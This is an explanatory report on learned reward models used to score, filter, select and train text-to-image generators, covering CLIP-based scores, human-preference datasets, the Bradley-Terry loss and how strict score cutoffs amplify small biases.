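# Learned reward models as scoring functions in text-to-image generation

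## What a reward model is and where it sits in an image pipeline

A text-to-image model, or generator, turns a written prompt and random noise into an image. A reward model is a separate learned function that takes an image, usually together with its prompt, and returns one number meant to measure how good the image is. It can be written as R(I, p), where I is the image and p is the prompt. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect more of a numerical reward, but developers of image systems also use reward models when they aren't training anything. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an audit of widely used reward models, lists their uses as filtering training data, evaluating generators, guiding training and screening finished images.

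Image pipelines use reward models because they handle more images than people could score. *WeLM-Image* (2026), an image system that Tencent built for WeChat, started from about 5 billion images. A person looking at one image per second, without sleep, would need about 158 years to see them all.

### From noise to image

Most current generators are diffusion models or closely related flow models. They usually work on a smaller grid of numbers called a latent instead of on pixels, because a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 numbers (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Visual Generation in the New Era*). An encoder network turns images into latents, typically shrinking each side by a factor of eight, and a decoder network turns latents back into images.

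To train a flow model, engineers take the latent z of a real image, draw random noise ε of the same size, pick a time t between 0 and 1, and mix the two:

z_t = (1 − t)z + tε

The mixture goes from the clean image z at t = 0 to pure noise ε at t = 1. The network receives the mixture, the time and the prompt, and predicts the velocity ε − z, which is the direction from the image to the noise. Training minimizes the squared error of that prediction. A classic diffusion model is similar but predicts the added noise instead.

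Generation runs the other way. The program starts from fresh noise at t = 1, uses the network to predict the velocity, moves a little towards t = 0, and repeats. *Steering Fields* (2026) gives the usual step, in which the new latent is the old latent plus the change in t times the predicted velocity. For example, if one number in the latent has a clean value of 2 and a noise value of −1, its velocity is −3. A step from t = 1 to t = 0.5 gives −1 + (−0.5)(−3) = 0.5, and a second step to t = 0 gives 2. A real network doesn't have the clean value, so it predicts an average over the images that would fit. This makes the path bend, so more steps are needed. The base version of WeLM-Image uses 50, and a version trained specially for speed uses eight. The early steps largely determine content and layout, and the late ones fill in detail.

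Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so there are always alternatives to score. The prompt also leaves most of the picture unspecified. For example, "A photo of a doctor working at the hospital", which Magid and colleagues used in their tests, does not specify the doctor's age, sex, skin colour or expression, or the light in the room. The generator fills in these details from patterns in its training data, and any function that ranks the pictures also ranks those details.

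### CLIP and cosine similarity

Many scoring functions are built on CLIP, a model OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying texts. Each training step compared every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, then adjusted both networks to move the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of the roughly one billion mismatched pairs farther apart.

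Cosine similarity measures how close two vectors are by the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If both vectors have length 1, you can calculate it by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products, as the survey *Generative Models* (2026) notes. For example, an image at (0.6, 0.8) and a caption at (0.8, 0.6) have similarity 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. With a caption at (0.8, −0.6), the similarity is 0.

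*CLIPScore* (Hessel et al., 2021) multiplies the cosine similarity by 2.5 and sets negative values to zero. The score was designed to grade captions written for photographs, and developers of image generators later used the same formula to grade images made for prompts. Hessel and colleagues observed similarities only between about 0 and 0.4, so they multiplied by 2.5 to stretch that range to roughly 0 to 1. A similarity of 0.3 becomes a score of 0.75, but this does not mean that the image is 75% correct.

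### Kinds of scoring function

The functions in use differ in what they take in and in what their builders trained them to predict.

| Kind | Input | Trained to predict | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model | Image and prompt | Which image people chose | PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv3 |
| Alignment score | Image and prompt | Whether image and text belong together, or the answer to a question about the image | CLIPScore, VQAScore |
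| Aesthetic predictor | Image only | How pleasing people find the image | LAION aesthetic predictor |
| Vision-language judge | Image, prompt and written instructions | Text in general; scoring is a task set by the instructions | Qwen3-VL |
| Safety classifier | Image only | Whether the image falls in a forbidden category | OpenNSFW2, NudeNet |

An alignment score is meant to measure only whether an image shows what the prompt asked for. CLIPScore does this loosely. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, explain that CLIP's text network treats a sentence almost as a bag of words, so it barely distinguishes a horse eating grass from grass eating a horse. Their alternative, VQAScore, puts the prompt into a question ("Does this figure show…?"), gives the question and image to a model trained to answer questions about pictures,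 and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. *DEPICT* (2026), a newer alignment score built from many small yes/no questions, still includes VQAScore's question word for word.

An aesthetic predictor is usually a small model on top of CLIP's image vector. It never receives the prompt, so an attractive picture of a lighthouse gets the same score even if the user asked for a doctor. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives this as one reason to use preference models, which learn from people's choices between images and so account for both appearance and the prompt. PickScore was trained on more than 500,000 generated images with users' choices, and HPSv2, which is also built on CLIP, was trained on 798,000 choices over 433,000 pairs, according to *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026).

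Training on human choices does not by itself make a model sensitive to the details of a prompt, though. Lin and colleagues ran several scorers on Winoground, a test whose items each have two images and two captions that must be matched in both directions. Guessing gets 16.7% of items fully right, and people get 85.5%. CLIPScore got 7.8%, and PickScore, a CLIP model further trained on human choices, got 6.8%.

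A vision-language judge is a general model that reads images and text and that an engineer prompts for a score. In *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), the judge outputs a code for one of four bands between 0 and 100, because prompting for digits directly brought out a bias towards particular digits. The score is the average over the bands, weighted by the probability of each code. If the judge assigns a probability of 70% to the band 51–75 and 30% to 76–100, and each band counts at its midpoint, the score is 0.7 × 63 + 0.3 × 88 = 70.5. A rubric reward breaks the request into explicit questions for such a judge. For the doctor prompt, these might be whether there is a doctor, whether the place is a hospital, whether the doctor is working and whether the result looks like a photo.

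Unlike reward models, safety classifiers are used to check whether an image's score, for nudity for example, is above or below a threshold, rather than to find the image with the lowest score.

These kinds overlap in practice. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups scorers by their underlying network, which puts PickScore with the aesthetic predictor because both are built on CLIP. Faults in a shared network can therefore affect scorers with very different names.

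### One prompt through the pipeline

Scores first affect the images produced for the doctor prompt during data filtering, before anyone types the prompt, because they help determine which existing pictures of doctors the generator learns from. WeLM-Image kept about 0.6 billion of its 5 billion images, or 12%, after removing small, blurred, duplicate and unsafe ones, and used an in-house aesthetic score to adjust the mix of what remained. Intern Lumina U2 dropped images that scored under 60 for following the text, then kept only the top 70% of the rest by aesthetic score. An aesthetic cutoff like this could easily remove a truthful but ugly photo of a night ward. Only the engineers see these decisions, mostly as a count of files removed.

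Developers also use reward models to compare two versions of a generator. Both versions get the same prompts, including the one for an image of a doctor, and a reward model scores the results. The scores determine which version looks better and perhaps which one the company releases. This is the most public use of reward models because the scores appear in papers, but readers see only a summary. For instance, Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models reports mean scores and a win rate, which is how often a method ranks first on a prompt. Readers can't learn from either number what the images of doctors looked like.

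In training, the generator makes a group of images for the prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator so that images like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The scores therefore affect what kind of doctor every later user will tend to get. No one sees the individual scoring decisions, because their effects are spread across billions of parameters. WeLM-Image used four vision-language rewards in training, which scored match with the prompt, aesthetics, rendered text and natural appearance. For portrait prompts, it gave extra weight to aesthetics and to detecting deformed bodies.

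Selection happens after the user submits a prompt. In best-of-N, the system generates N images from different starting noise and delivers the one with the highest score. The user sees only that image and can't tell that others were made. A related method leaves the generator unchanged and uses the score to adjust the starting noise.

The last use is blocking, where a safety classifier checks the finished image and the system withholds it if the result crosses a threshold. Here the user at least notices that something happened, though usually not why. People choose what counts as unsafe, and researchers choose differently. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) counts an image as a failure at a probability of 0.5 from the classifier OpenNSFW2. Magid and colleagues used a classifier with four levels and counted everything above "neutral". *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) labels an image unsafe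 if NudeNet, which detects body parts, finds any of five listed parts. The list includes exposed female breasts but not bare male chests, so a picture of a doctor examining a patient could pass or fail depending on the patient's sex.

### Why a score is a proxy

The builder wants a picture that serves the person who asked for it. No program can measure that directly, so the score is used as a proxy. Even a preference model's score is a proxy, because the model predicts the choices of particular people between images from particular generators, and other users may want something else. A single score also loses information. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes how one number compresses many separate preferences, so nobody can tell from the number alone whether an image scored well for its content or its contrast.

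Every proxy has errors, and how much they matter depends on how developers use the score. Suppose a generator produces bright and dim pictures of doctors equally often, and people like both equally. The scores of the dim pictures are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the reward model adds an undeserved 0.1 to the scores of the bright ones, which are therefore spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1. A developer who only reads the scores will find that the two averages differ by about 0.1, however many pictures they include, which is a small and tolerable error.

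If the system now keeps the highest-scoring of N candidates, the share of bright pictures among those that users receive is 1 − (0.95^N + 0.05^N)/2. That is 50% for N = 1, 59% for N = 4, 78% for N = 16, and 98% for N = 64. The share rises even though the reward model hasn't changed, because only a bright picture can score above 1, and at least one of 64 candidates nearly always does. The harder the system searches for a high score, the more its results come from the region where the score is wrong.

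Training can go further than selection because it is not limited to what the generator would have produced anyway. It can raise the score by increasing brightness or saturation while the picture gets no better or gets worse, which is known as reward hacking. Magid and colleagues found a similar contrast in images of people. The score gaps between racial groups could look minor, but the apparent race of the person shown changed greatly when they optimised images for the score.

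### What counts as a value judgement

Some errors are misreadings of the image, such as a high score for a doctor with six fingers. Other scores are harder to call errors. Suppose the doctor prompt yields two equally sharp and accurate photos, one of a smiling doctor in a sunlit ward and one of a tired doctor in a dim corridor at night. If a reward model regularly scores the smiling doctor higher, it applies a preference about mood that the user never expressed. In this report, a value judgement is a preference about people, style, mood or content that a reward model applies although the prompt did not ask for it.

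Many users would probably pick the smiling doctor too, and the preference may do little harm as a default. It becomes a problem when someone asks for the tired doctor. *Position* (2025), which argues that training towards one universal taste narrows artistic expression, tests for this problem. It scores a conventional image and a deliberately unconventional one under the ordinary prompt, then again under a prompt that explicitly asks for the unconventional look. If a reward model still scores the conventional image higher under the second prompt, its learned preference has outweighed the request. The paper also runs the test on plain CLIP and BLIP (another image-text model), neither of them trained on human preferences, to check whether models of this size can follow such prompts at all.

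## Building a reward model from human judgements

To build most preference models, teams collect prompts, generate several images for each, ask people which image is better, and train a network to score the chosen images higher. Nearly every step involves a decision about whose taste counts, and these decisions aren't visible in the finished score.

### Prompts and candidate images

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected judgements through a web application from people who wanted to generate images. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and clicked the better one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the losing image with a new one and the user chose again. One drawback is that some prompts recur often. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports that prompts occurring more than 50 times make up only 4.7% of Pick-a-Pic's distinct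 prompts but 34.9% of its examples. To offset this, Kirstain and colleagues gave examples with frequent prompts less weight in training.

Other teams took prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts written by users. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to pick 10,000 varied prompts for *ImageReward*, and 8,878 of them ended up with valid annotations. Wu and colleagues found that 15% of DiffusionDB's prompts name the illustrator Greg Rutkowski and 28.5% mention the art website ArtStation, so they had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts as plain sentences with fewer style words. For example, a request for the goddess Isis as both a Renaissance oil painting and a hyperrealist picture became "a regal depiction of the Egyptian goddess Isis". This removed a contradiction that could confuse annotators, but it also removed the requested style, so annotators could judge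 style only by their own taste.

The candidate images set the range of quality that the model learns to judge. Pick-a-Pic's images came from Stable Diffusion and its variants. Wu and colleagues used nine generators, though only four supplied training images. They also added real photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also used nine generators, and 20% of its pairs came from a single generator with different settings.

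Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, added newer generators and 57,759 high-quality photographs, so that annotators would also see how good a real picture can look. They started with about 5 million photographs from the internet and kept those that an aesthetic predictor scored highest in each category. They trained this predictor themselves because the open-source one strongly favoured oil paintings. A learned score therefore chose the photographs that represented good photography in the human comparisons used to train HPSv3.

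### What the annotators are asked

Each team's instructions defined "better" differently. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) quotes several of the instructions and reports an experiment showing that the wording changes how strongly people favour attractive faces. The backbone in the table is the existing network that each team adapted into a scorer.

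| Dataset and model | Choices | Source of images | Annotators | Question | Backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic, PickScore (2023) | 583,747 | Stable Diffusion variants | 4,375 users of the web application | "Click the image you personally prefer" | CLIP |
| ImageRewardDB, ImageReward (2023) | 136,892 | DiffusionDB | Staff of an annotation company, 95.8% with college-level education | Rank four to nine images by "image-text alignment, high fidelity, and harmlessness" | BLIP |
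| HPDv2, HPSv2 and its update HPSv2.1 (2023) | 798,090 | Nine generators and COCO photographs | 57 contractors without art training | Rank images by "personal aesthetic appeal", "text-image alignment" and "image quality" | CLIP |
| MHP, MPS (2024) | 918,315 | Nine generators | 198 crowd workers, including inspectors | Rate both images from 1 to 5 for aesthetics, detail, match with the prompt and overall quality | CLIP |
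| HPDv3, HPSv3 (2025) | 1.17 million | 16 generators, photographs and Midjourney | 9 to 19 people per pair, plus choices by Midjourney users | "choose the one you prefer", weighing detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities | Qwen2-VL-7B |

The first four datasets are largely outdated as records of what generators can do. HPSv3 gives Stable Diffusion 2.0, one of the main sources of images in HPDv2, an average score of −0.24, against 10.55 for the newer generator Kolors. Researchers still use the reward models, however. Mannering and colleagues tested PickScore, ImageReward, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 in 2026, and describe such models as routine tools for training and evaluating generators. *FestDPO* (2026), which describes a way to train fast generators on preferences, still uses the second version of Pick-a-Pic, with 851,293 pairs.

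Instructions also have to settle conflicts between criteria. Xu and colleagues told annotators that fidelity and harmlessness usually matter more than matching the prompt. Fidelity meant that things have their proper form, so a unicorn has one horn and Spider-Man has two legs. An image that matched the prompt clearly better could still win if it was only slightly worse otherwise. Harmful images included any that cause psychological discomfort, so if a user asks for an unsettling picture, this rule counts against an image that follows the prompt.

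HPDv2's annotators similarly put image quality ahead of the match with the prompt, according to Magid and colleagues. HPDv3's annotators were told not to consider only the match between text and image. Pick-a-Pic had no such rule, yet Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chooses a more attractive image than plain CLIP does, sometimes one that matches the prompt less well.

### Gathering and cleaning the choices

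Pick-a-Pic's users judged images for their own prompts, so they knew what they wanted. But they were anonymous volunteers, which made careless answers harder to control. Kirstain and colleagues required a Gmail or Discord login, banned users who judged unreasonably fast and removed prompts with sexual phrases. Hired annotators are easier to train and check, but they have to guess what the person who wrote the prompt wanted.

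Hired annotators usually rank several images at once, because a ranking of k images yields up to k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Four images give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The number of pairs in a dataset is therefore larger than the number of rankings behind them. For example, 645,090 of HPDv2's 798,090 choices come from 107,515 rankings of four images, each made by one person.

Annotators often disagree about which of two images is better. Xu and colleagues found that two annotators picked the same image in 65.3% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Agreement depends heavily on the images. Wu and colleagues measured 93.1% agreement when annotators compared images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the weaker generator GLIDE, but only 62.1% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2, which were closer in quality. Annotators can easily agree that a broken image is worse, but their choice depends more on taste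 when both images are good.

The teams handled disagreement differently. Zhang and colleagues averaged three people's judgements of each pair, had inspectors check 20% of the data, and relabelled whatever differed greatly from the inspectors' answers. Wu and colleagues tested applicants but set no fixed standard, and could hire someone who made unusual choices but explained them well. They accepted 61% of applicants. The HPSv3 team was much stricter.

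### HPSv3's annotators and its 95% rule

Ma and colleagues screened annotators for HPDv3 by comparing their judgements with those of professional artists. Twenty artists first judged 600 pairs of images, on which they reached 80% agreement. Each applicant then judged 20 of these pairs and had to match the artists' choices on at least 16.

This test keeps out careless people, since someone who guesses passes only 0.6% of the time, but it also keeps out careful people whose taste differs from the artists'. An applicant who agrees with the artists on 90% of pairs passes 96% of the time, while one who agrees on 70% passes 24%.

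The resulting group was fairly young, with 88.95% aged between 18 and 40 and 38.65% in the largest age group, 21 to 30. Ma and colleagues present this as an advantage because such people know current fashion trends. However, they also write in their limitations section that they did not collect annotators' ages, which contradicts these figures.

Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair. Of the newly annotated pairs, the team trained HPSv3 only on those that reached 95% confidence. Confidence differs from the share of votes. In one of the paper's examples, eight votes out of nine (89%) give a confidence of 0.98. The paper also gives a 90% agreement threshold for the dataset.

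The rule removes pairs on which some annotators clicked carelessly, but also pairs on which everyone looked carefully and wanted different things, because the votes look the same in both cases. Suppose 11 of 19 annotators choose the sunlit, smiling doctor from the earlier example and 8 choose the tired one. The rule removes the pair, and with it the evidence that eight people preferred the tired doctor. It keeps a pair with one sharp image and one accidentally blurred image. The model can then learn from many examples that sharp and bright images win, with few examples of people disagreeing about that. It will still score the two doctor images, but only by extrapolating from pairs on which nearly everyone agreed.

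*Position* makes this criticism too, arguing that preferences for unconventional images would appear exactly where annotators disagree. But it overstates the threshold's role by saying that HPSv3 was trained only on pairs above it. The threshold applied to 652,000 of about 1.52 million training pairs, or 43%. Another 250,000 came from HPDv2 and were filtered by a model that the team had trained on hand-picked examples. The remaining 620,000 were choices from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and Midjourney.

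### The backbone

After collecting human choices, researchers adapt a backbone model to output a single score. PickScore keeps CLIP's design and takes the dot product of the image and text vectors. ImageReward uses BLIP to combine image and text features, then a small added network turns them into a score. HPSv3 adds a similar network to Qwen2-VL, a general vision-language model. MPS gives CLIP an additional input, a list of words such as "light", "color" and "clarity" that represents one kind of preference. This lets the same model score aesthetics, detail and match with the prompt separately.

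The choice of backbone can greatly affect accuracy. Ma and colleagues trained three backbones under the same conditions and measured how often each picked the image that people had chosen in HPDv3's test pairs. CLIP scored 63.5%, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL 66.3%, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL 76.9%. Larger backbones take more computation to train. PickScore's training took less than an hour on eight GPUs, whereas HPSv3's used 48 GPUs and two passes through its data.

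### The Bradley-Terry loss

The network outputs a score, but the data contain only choices. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two. If two images for the same prompt have scores R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person picks the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a larger gap between them brings it closer to 0 or 1. The loss for one choice is −ln of the probability the model assigned to the chosen image. Training changes the network to reduce the average loss.

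For example, scores of 1.2 and 0.4 differ by 0.8, so the model gives the first image a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69 of winning. If it wins, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the second image wins, the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17. The less likely result also has a stronger effect on the scores, because the size of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference equals the probability that the model gave to the outcome that did not occur. This is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

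The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 produce the same probability and loss as scores of 1.2 and 0.4. Since both images in a pair always share a prompt, training also doesn't directly make scores comparable across prompts. A picture of a doctor with a score of 8 is not necessarily better than a picture of a lighthouse with a score of 6.

PickScore's loss is written differently, as the divergence between the predicted and actual preference, but Ma and colleagues show that it reduces to the same formula whenever one image wins. For a tie, Kirstain and colleagues set the target at 0.5 for each image, which pushes the model to score the two images similarly.

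HPSv3 adds an estimate of uncertainty by predicting a mean and a standard deviation for each image's score, instead of one fixed score. It then averages the winning probability over the possible scores. If the two means are still 1.2 and 0.4 but each score has a standard deviation of 1, the first image's probability of winning falls from 0.69 to about 0.64. The network can therefore avoid confident predictions on uncertain pairs. This raised accuracy on HPDv3 only from 76.3% to 76.9%, and on Pick-a-Pic from 70.6% to 72.8%.

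### How majority taste hardens

Suppose many people compare the two doctors and 60% choose the smiling one. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability is also 0.6, which requires a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. So far the model is accurate, because the small gap represents a narrow majority.

A program that maximises the score will always choose the smiling doctor over the tired one. Out of 1,000 users with the same tastes as the annotators, 400 would get the picture they like less. The gap between the scores reflects the size of the majority, but the program uses only which score is higher. A 90/10 split would give a gap of 2.20, and the program would still deliver the smiling doctor to everyone.

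Sometimes a team loses this information even earlier, by recording only the majority vote. The smiling doctor's 60% then becomes 100% in the training data. The loss for that pair keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, from 0.51 at a gap of 0.41 to 0.13 at a gap of 2, so training pushes the scores further apart than people's choices justify.

More annotators would make the measurement of the split more precise but would not solve this problem, because R(I, p) has no input for the user. Pick-a-Pic records which anonymous user made each choice, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses this to learn separate rewards for the 631 users with the most comparisons. It holds out 50 pairs from each user to test whether the personal reward predicts those choices. This only works for people who have already made many choices, whereas a shared model can score images for a new user immediately.

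### Testing on held-out pairs

The last step is to count how often the model gives the higher score to the image people chose, using pairs left out of training. The test prompts should also be new, or the model may do well by memorizing them. Kirstain and colleagues took 1,000 prompts, each from a different user, used half to choose the best version of the model and half for the final test, and removed every example with those prompts from the training data.

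PickScore scored 70.5% on this test, and human annotators scored 68.0%. Random guessing scored 56.8% because the scoring gives partial credit for ties. Kirstain et al. call PickScore's result superhuman, but their annotators were friends and colleagues who didn't know what the original users had in mind. PickScore predicted the users' choices slightly better than these annotators did, which doesn't show that it measures image quality better than people can judge it.

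Disagreement between people also limits how accurate a model can be. If people split 60/40 on a pair of images, even a model that picks the majority's favourite will match only 60% of their choices. When a model's accuracy is 70%, some of the remaining 30% may therefore reflect disagreement between people rather than mistakes by the model.

The choice of test pairs affects the result too. ImageReward's 65.14% comes from 466 prompts whose annotators agreed with the researchers more than other annotators did, so it partly measures agreement with the researchers. The test procedure can matter just as much. Ma and colleagues reported 72.8% for HPSv3 on Pick-a-Pic, but *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 65.1% for the released model under Pick-a-Pic's official procedure, which is below PickScore's result.

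Ma and colleagues also trained HPSv3's network on one older dataset at a time. When trained on Pick-a-Pic's choices, it scored 70.6% on Pick-a-Pic's test and 61.0% on ImageReward's. Training on ImageReward's choices instead gave 64.4% on Pick-a-Pic's test and 65.5% on ImageReward's. The network learned noticeably different judgements from the two datasets, which came from different groups of people answering different questions.

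### Scores without human preferences

Several methods avoid collecting preferences. VQAScore, a question-answering model's probability that the image shows what the prompt describes, needs no annotators and measures how well the image fits the prompt, so no group's idea of a beautiful picture enters through preference labels. But it gives little help in choosing between two images that both fit. If the smiling doctor gets 0.93 and the tired doctor 0.90, the difference may mean nothing, yet a system that maximises the score will always choose the smiling one. The question-answering model also has its own learned associations, and Magid and colleagues found demographic differences in its scores.

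CycleReward trains on comparisons made by programs rather than people. It relies on cycle consistency, which means that translating something into another form and back should return roughly the original. Given two captions for the same photograph, a generator makes a new image from each, and the caption whose image is closer to the photograph is labelled the better one. A reward model then learns from many such results, much as it would from human choices. Magid and colleagues class CycleReward as a measure of how well image and text match. The labels are cheap and consistent. They also favour complete captions, since an image generated from a caption that omits a hospital in the photograph probably won't show one. But a detail that the generator can't draw is unlikely to affect the result, and nobody has said which picture they prefer.

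Vision-language judges, which score images according to written instructions, are more flexible because a developer can change the criteria by rewriting the instructions, without new data or training. Their weak point is often perception. *Getting Space Right* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that such models struggle with depth and with objects that partly hide each other. If a prompt asks for a palm tree in front of a blue beach umbrella, a judge may recognise both objects but misjudge which is in front.

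Their alternative, SpatialCritic, breaks the prompt into separate claims and, when it is unsure of one, calls specialised tools that locate objects or estimate depth. Its training pairs also don't depend on taste. A language model writes a prompt and a second version that breaks one condition, for example by putting the umbrella in front. The same generator makes an image for each version, a larger vision-language model checks that the images differ as intended, and people inspect the pairs that pass. The image that satisfies the original prompt is the winner.

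On the team's own test, SpatialCritic picked the correct image 95.1% of the time. This figure can't be compared with the accuracy of the preference models, because each pair in this test has a right answer. The method works well for checking the position of an umbrella, but it can't determine whether a picture should be cheerful. Running the tools also takes additional computation.

### DiT-Reward and the generator's own features

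Yang and colleagues kept the human choices but changed the backbone. They reasoned that a generator must already represent composition, realism and the prompt in some form to draw a picture, so they turned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a generator with about 8 billion parameters, into a reward model called DiT-Reward. DiT stands for diffusion transformer, the type of network inside this generator.

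The generator's encoder turns the image into a latent. Because the network was trained on noisy latents, the program mixes in 0.5% noise, enough to make the latent resemble the usual input without damaging the picture. The network then processes the latent and the prompt together, as it would during generation. The program takes the image's internal features from 4 of the network's 38 layers, averages each layer's features over all positions in the picture, and joins the four averages into one long vector. A small added network turns this vector into a score. Yang and colleagues trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same data mixture as HPSv3.

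| Test set | HPSv3 | DiT-Reward |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 66.8% | 67.0% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 65.1% | 66.7% |
| HPDv2 | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| HPDv3 | 76.9% | 77.6% |

DiT-Reward's gains in accuracy are small. Its clearer advantage is speed, but only when the generator being trained uses the same kind of latent. DiT-Reward can then score the latent directly, without first decoding it into pixels, which makes it 1.65 times as fast as HPSv3.

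Because DiT-Reward uses the same data, it learns from the same annotators, with the same artists' test and the same discarded disagreements, but the two models reward somewhat different qualities. When Yang and colleagues trained one copy of a generator with each reward model, the copy trained with DiT-Reward made more realistic and detailed images, while the one trained with HPSv3 followed prompts somewhat better. Both copies eventually showed reward hacking. Training with HPSv3 tended to produce excessive saturation and contrast, while training with DiT-Reward tended to produce muted colours and unrequested faces. Yang and colleagues suggest that a backbone trained to generate images handles structure better, while one trained to interpret images and text handles instructions better.

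## Filtering training images by score

Developers usually have far more images than they want to train on, so they score them and remove those below a cutoff. Any bias in the scores therefore affects what the generator learns to draw. Later training and selection can adjust the results, but they start from what the generator can already draw.

### A current filter, step by step

The paper on *Intern Lumina U2*, a system from October 2026, reports most of the data losses from its filter. The filter first checked that each file opened, that the image's sides were long enough, and that the prompt was neither empty nor too long. It also removed duplicates. A vision-language model wrote a short and a long replacement for any caption that was missing, wrong or too generic.

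A different vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-30B, then scored every image from 0 to 100 for aesthetics, image quality, structural richness and prompt following. The filter applied two of these scores and a rule about text, in the order below. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the number and percentage of images kept.

| Step | English source | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|
| Images scored | about 22.8 million | about 31.2 million |
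| Required text missing or illegible | −4.33 million | −6.92 million |
| Prompt following below 60 | −4.75 million | −6.26 million |
| Aesthetics below about 74 | about −3.3 million | about −4.0 million |
| Kept | 10.51 million (46%) | 14.02 million (45%) |

The team had already curated the photographs in both sources, but more than half still failed the filtering. The aesthetic step removed the fewest images, partly because it came last. The team set the aesthetic cutoff to keep the top 70% of images globally, but somewhat more than 70% of the remaining images in these two sources passed, presumably because the team calculated the cutoff over a wider collection.

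The aesthetic score covers composition, colour, lighting and artistic expression. An image reaches 74 if the judge assigns about 44% probability to the top band (76–100) and the rest to the band below. The earlier example, with 30% on the top band, scored 70.5 and would fail, although that score is well above the middle of the scale.

The prompt-following cutoff can also depend on two models, one that wrote the caption and another that grades whether the image matches it. A low score can therefore mean that the image doesn't fit its caption, or that the two models interpret the picture differently.

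### Cutoffs in other systems

Other teams use different scorers, so their cutoffs are not equivalent even though they look similar. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes an open dataset of 103.8 million images for training generators. *JoyAI-Image* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator from the Chinese retailer JD.

| System | Scorer | Aesthetic cutoff |
|---|---|---|
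| *Intern Lumina U2* | Qwen3-VL-30B, a general vision-language judge | About 74 |
| MONET, from Aubin and colleagues | LAION aesthetic predictor | 5.0 |
| JoyAI-Image, main training, from Song and colleagues | Not named alongside the cutoffs | 3.0 for the smallest images, then 4.6 |
| JoyAI-Image, later training, from Song and colleagues | ArtiMuse, a vision-language model for aesthetics | 60, then 65 |

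The share of images that a cutoff removes is more informative than the cutoff's value. Aubin and colleagues started with about 2.85 billion images from LAION and COYO, two collections of web images. They removed images smaller than 512 by 512 pixels and those with an aesthetic score below 5.0, which left about 91 million, or 3%. They don't report how many images each of these two filters removed. After they added smaller sources and generated images, the pool held 121.1 million. Safety filters, further deduplication, blocked websites and watermark detectors together removed only 14% of that. They also used the aesthetic score, along with resolution, to choose which copy of a duplicated image to keep.

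Song and colleagues filtered more strictly as training moved to larger images. Besides the aesthetic cutoff, they used a technical quality filter that kept about 34% of images at the second stage and 20% at the third. The filter combines brightness, entropy (how varied the pixel values are), saturation and sharpness with three existing quality measures, one of which uses CLIP. It agreed with human judgements on 90% of a sample.

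For the final training images, the team kept an automatic cutoff of 65 and added human grading. Annotators graded aesthetics (weighted 50%), information density (30%) and purity of style (20%). Under the instructions, a casual snapshot with flat lighting scored zero for aesthetics, and a single object on a plain background scored zero for information density, even if it was well photographed. Song and colleagues expected 30–40% of images to receive a zero. When annotators scored dark artistic photographs too high or Chinese ink paintings too low, the team treated this as a calibration problem and retrained them with examples. The filter still relied on value judgements, but they were now in written instructions that others can read and dispute.

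### Why a strict cutoff magnifies a small difference

Suppose a predictor scores two equally large groups of pictures. The scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the mean is 5.0 in group A and 4.8 in group B. A random picture from A outscores a random picture from B only 59% of the time.

| Cutoff | Group A kept | Group B kept | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
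| 4.5 | 79.8% | 69.1% | 1.15 |
| 5.0 | 50.0% | 36.9% | 1.35 |
| 6.0 | 4.8% | 2.3% | 2.1 |
| 6.5 | 0.62% | 0.23% | 2.7 |

Group B makes up half the images before filtering, 42% after a cut at a score of 5.0, and 27% after a cut at 6.5. The predictor and the 0.2 gap between the groups' mean scores are the same in both cases.

The ratio grows because a bell curve falls faster the further you move from its centre, and B's centre is further from any high cutoff. At a score of x, the height of A's curve divided by the height of B's is

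e^(0.2(x − 4.9)/0.36)

This equals 1 at x = 4.9, halfway between the means, and each additional point multiplies it by about 1.74. A developer who checks only the two groups' average scores will therefore miss most of the effect of a strict cutoff.

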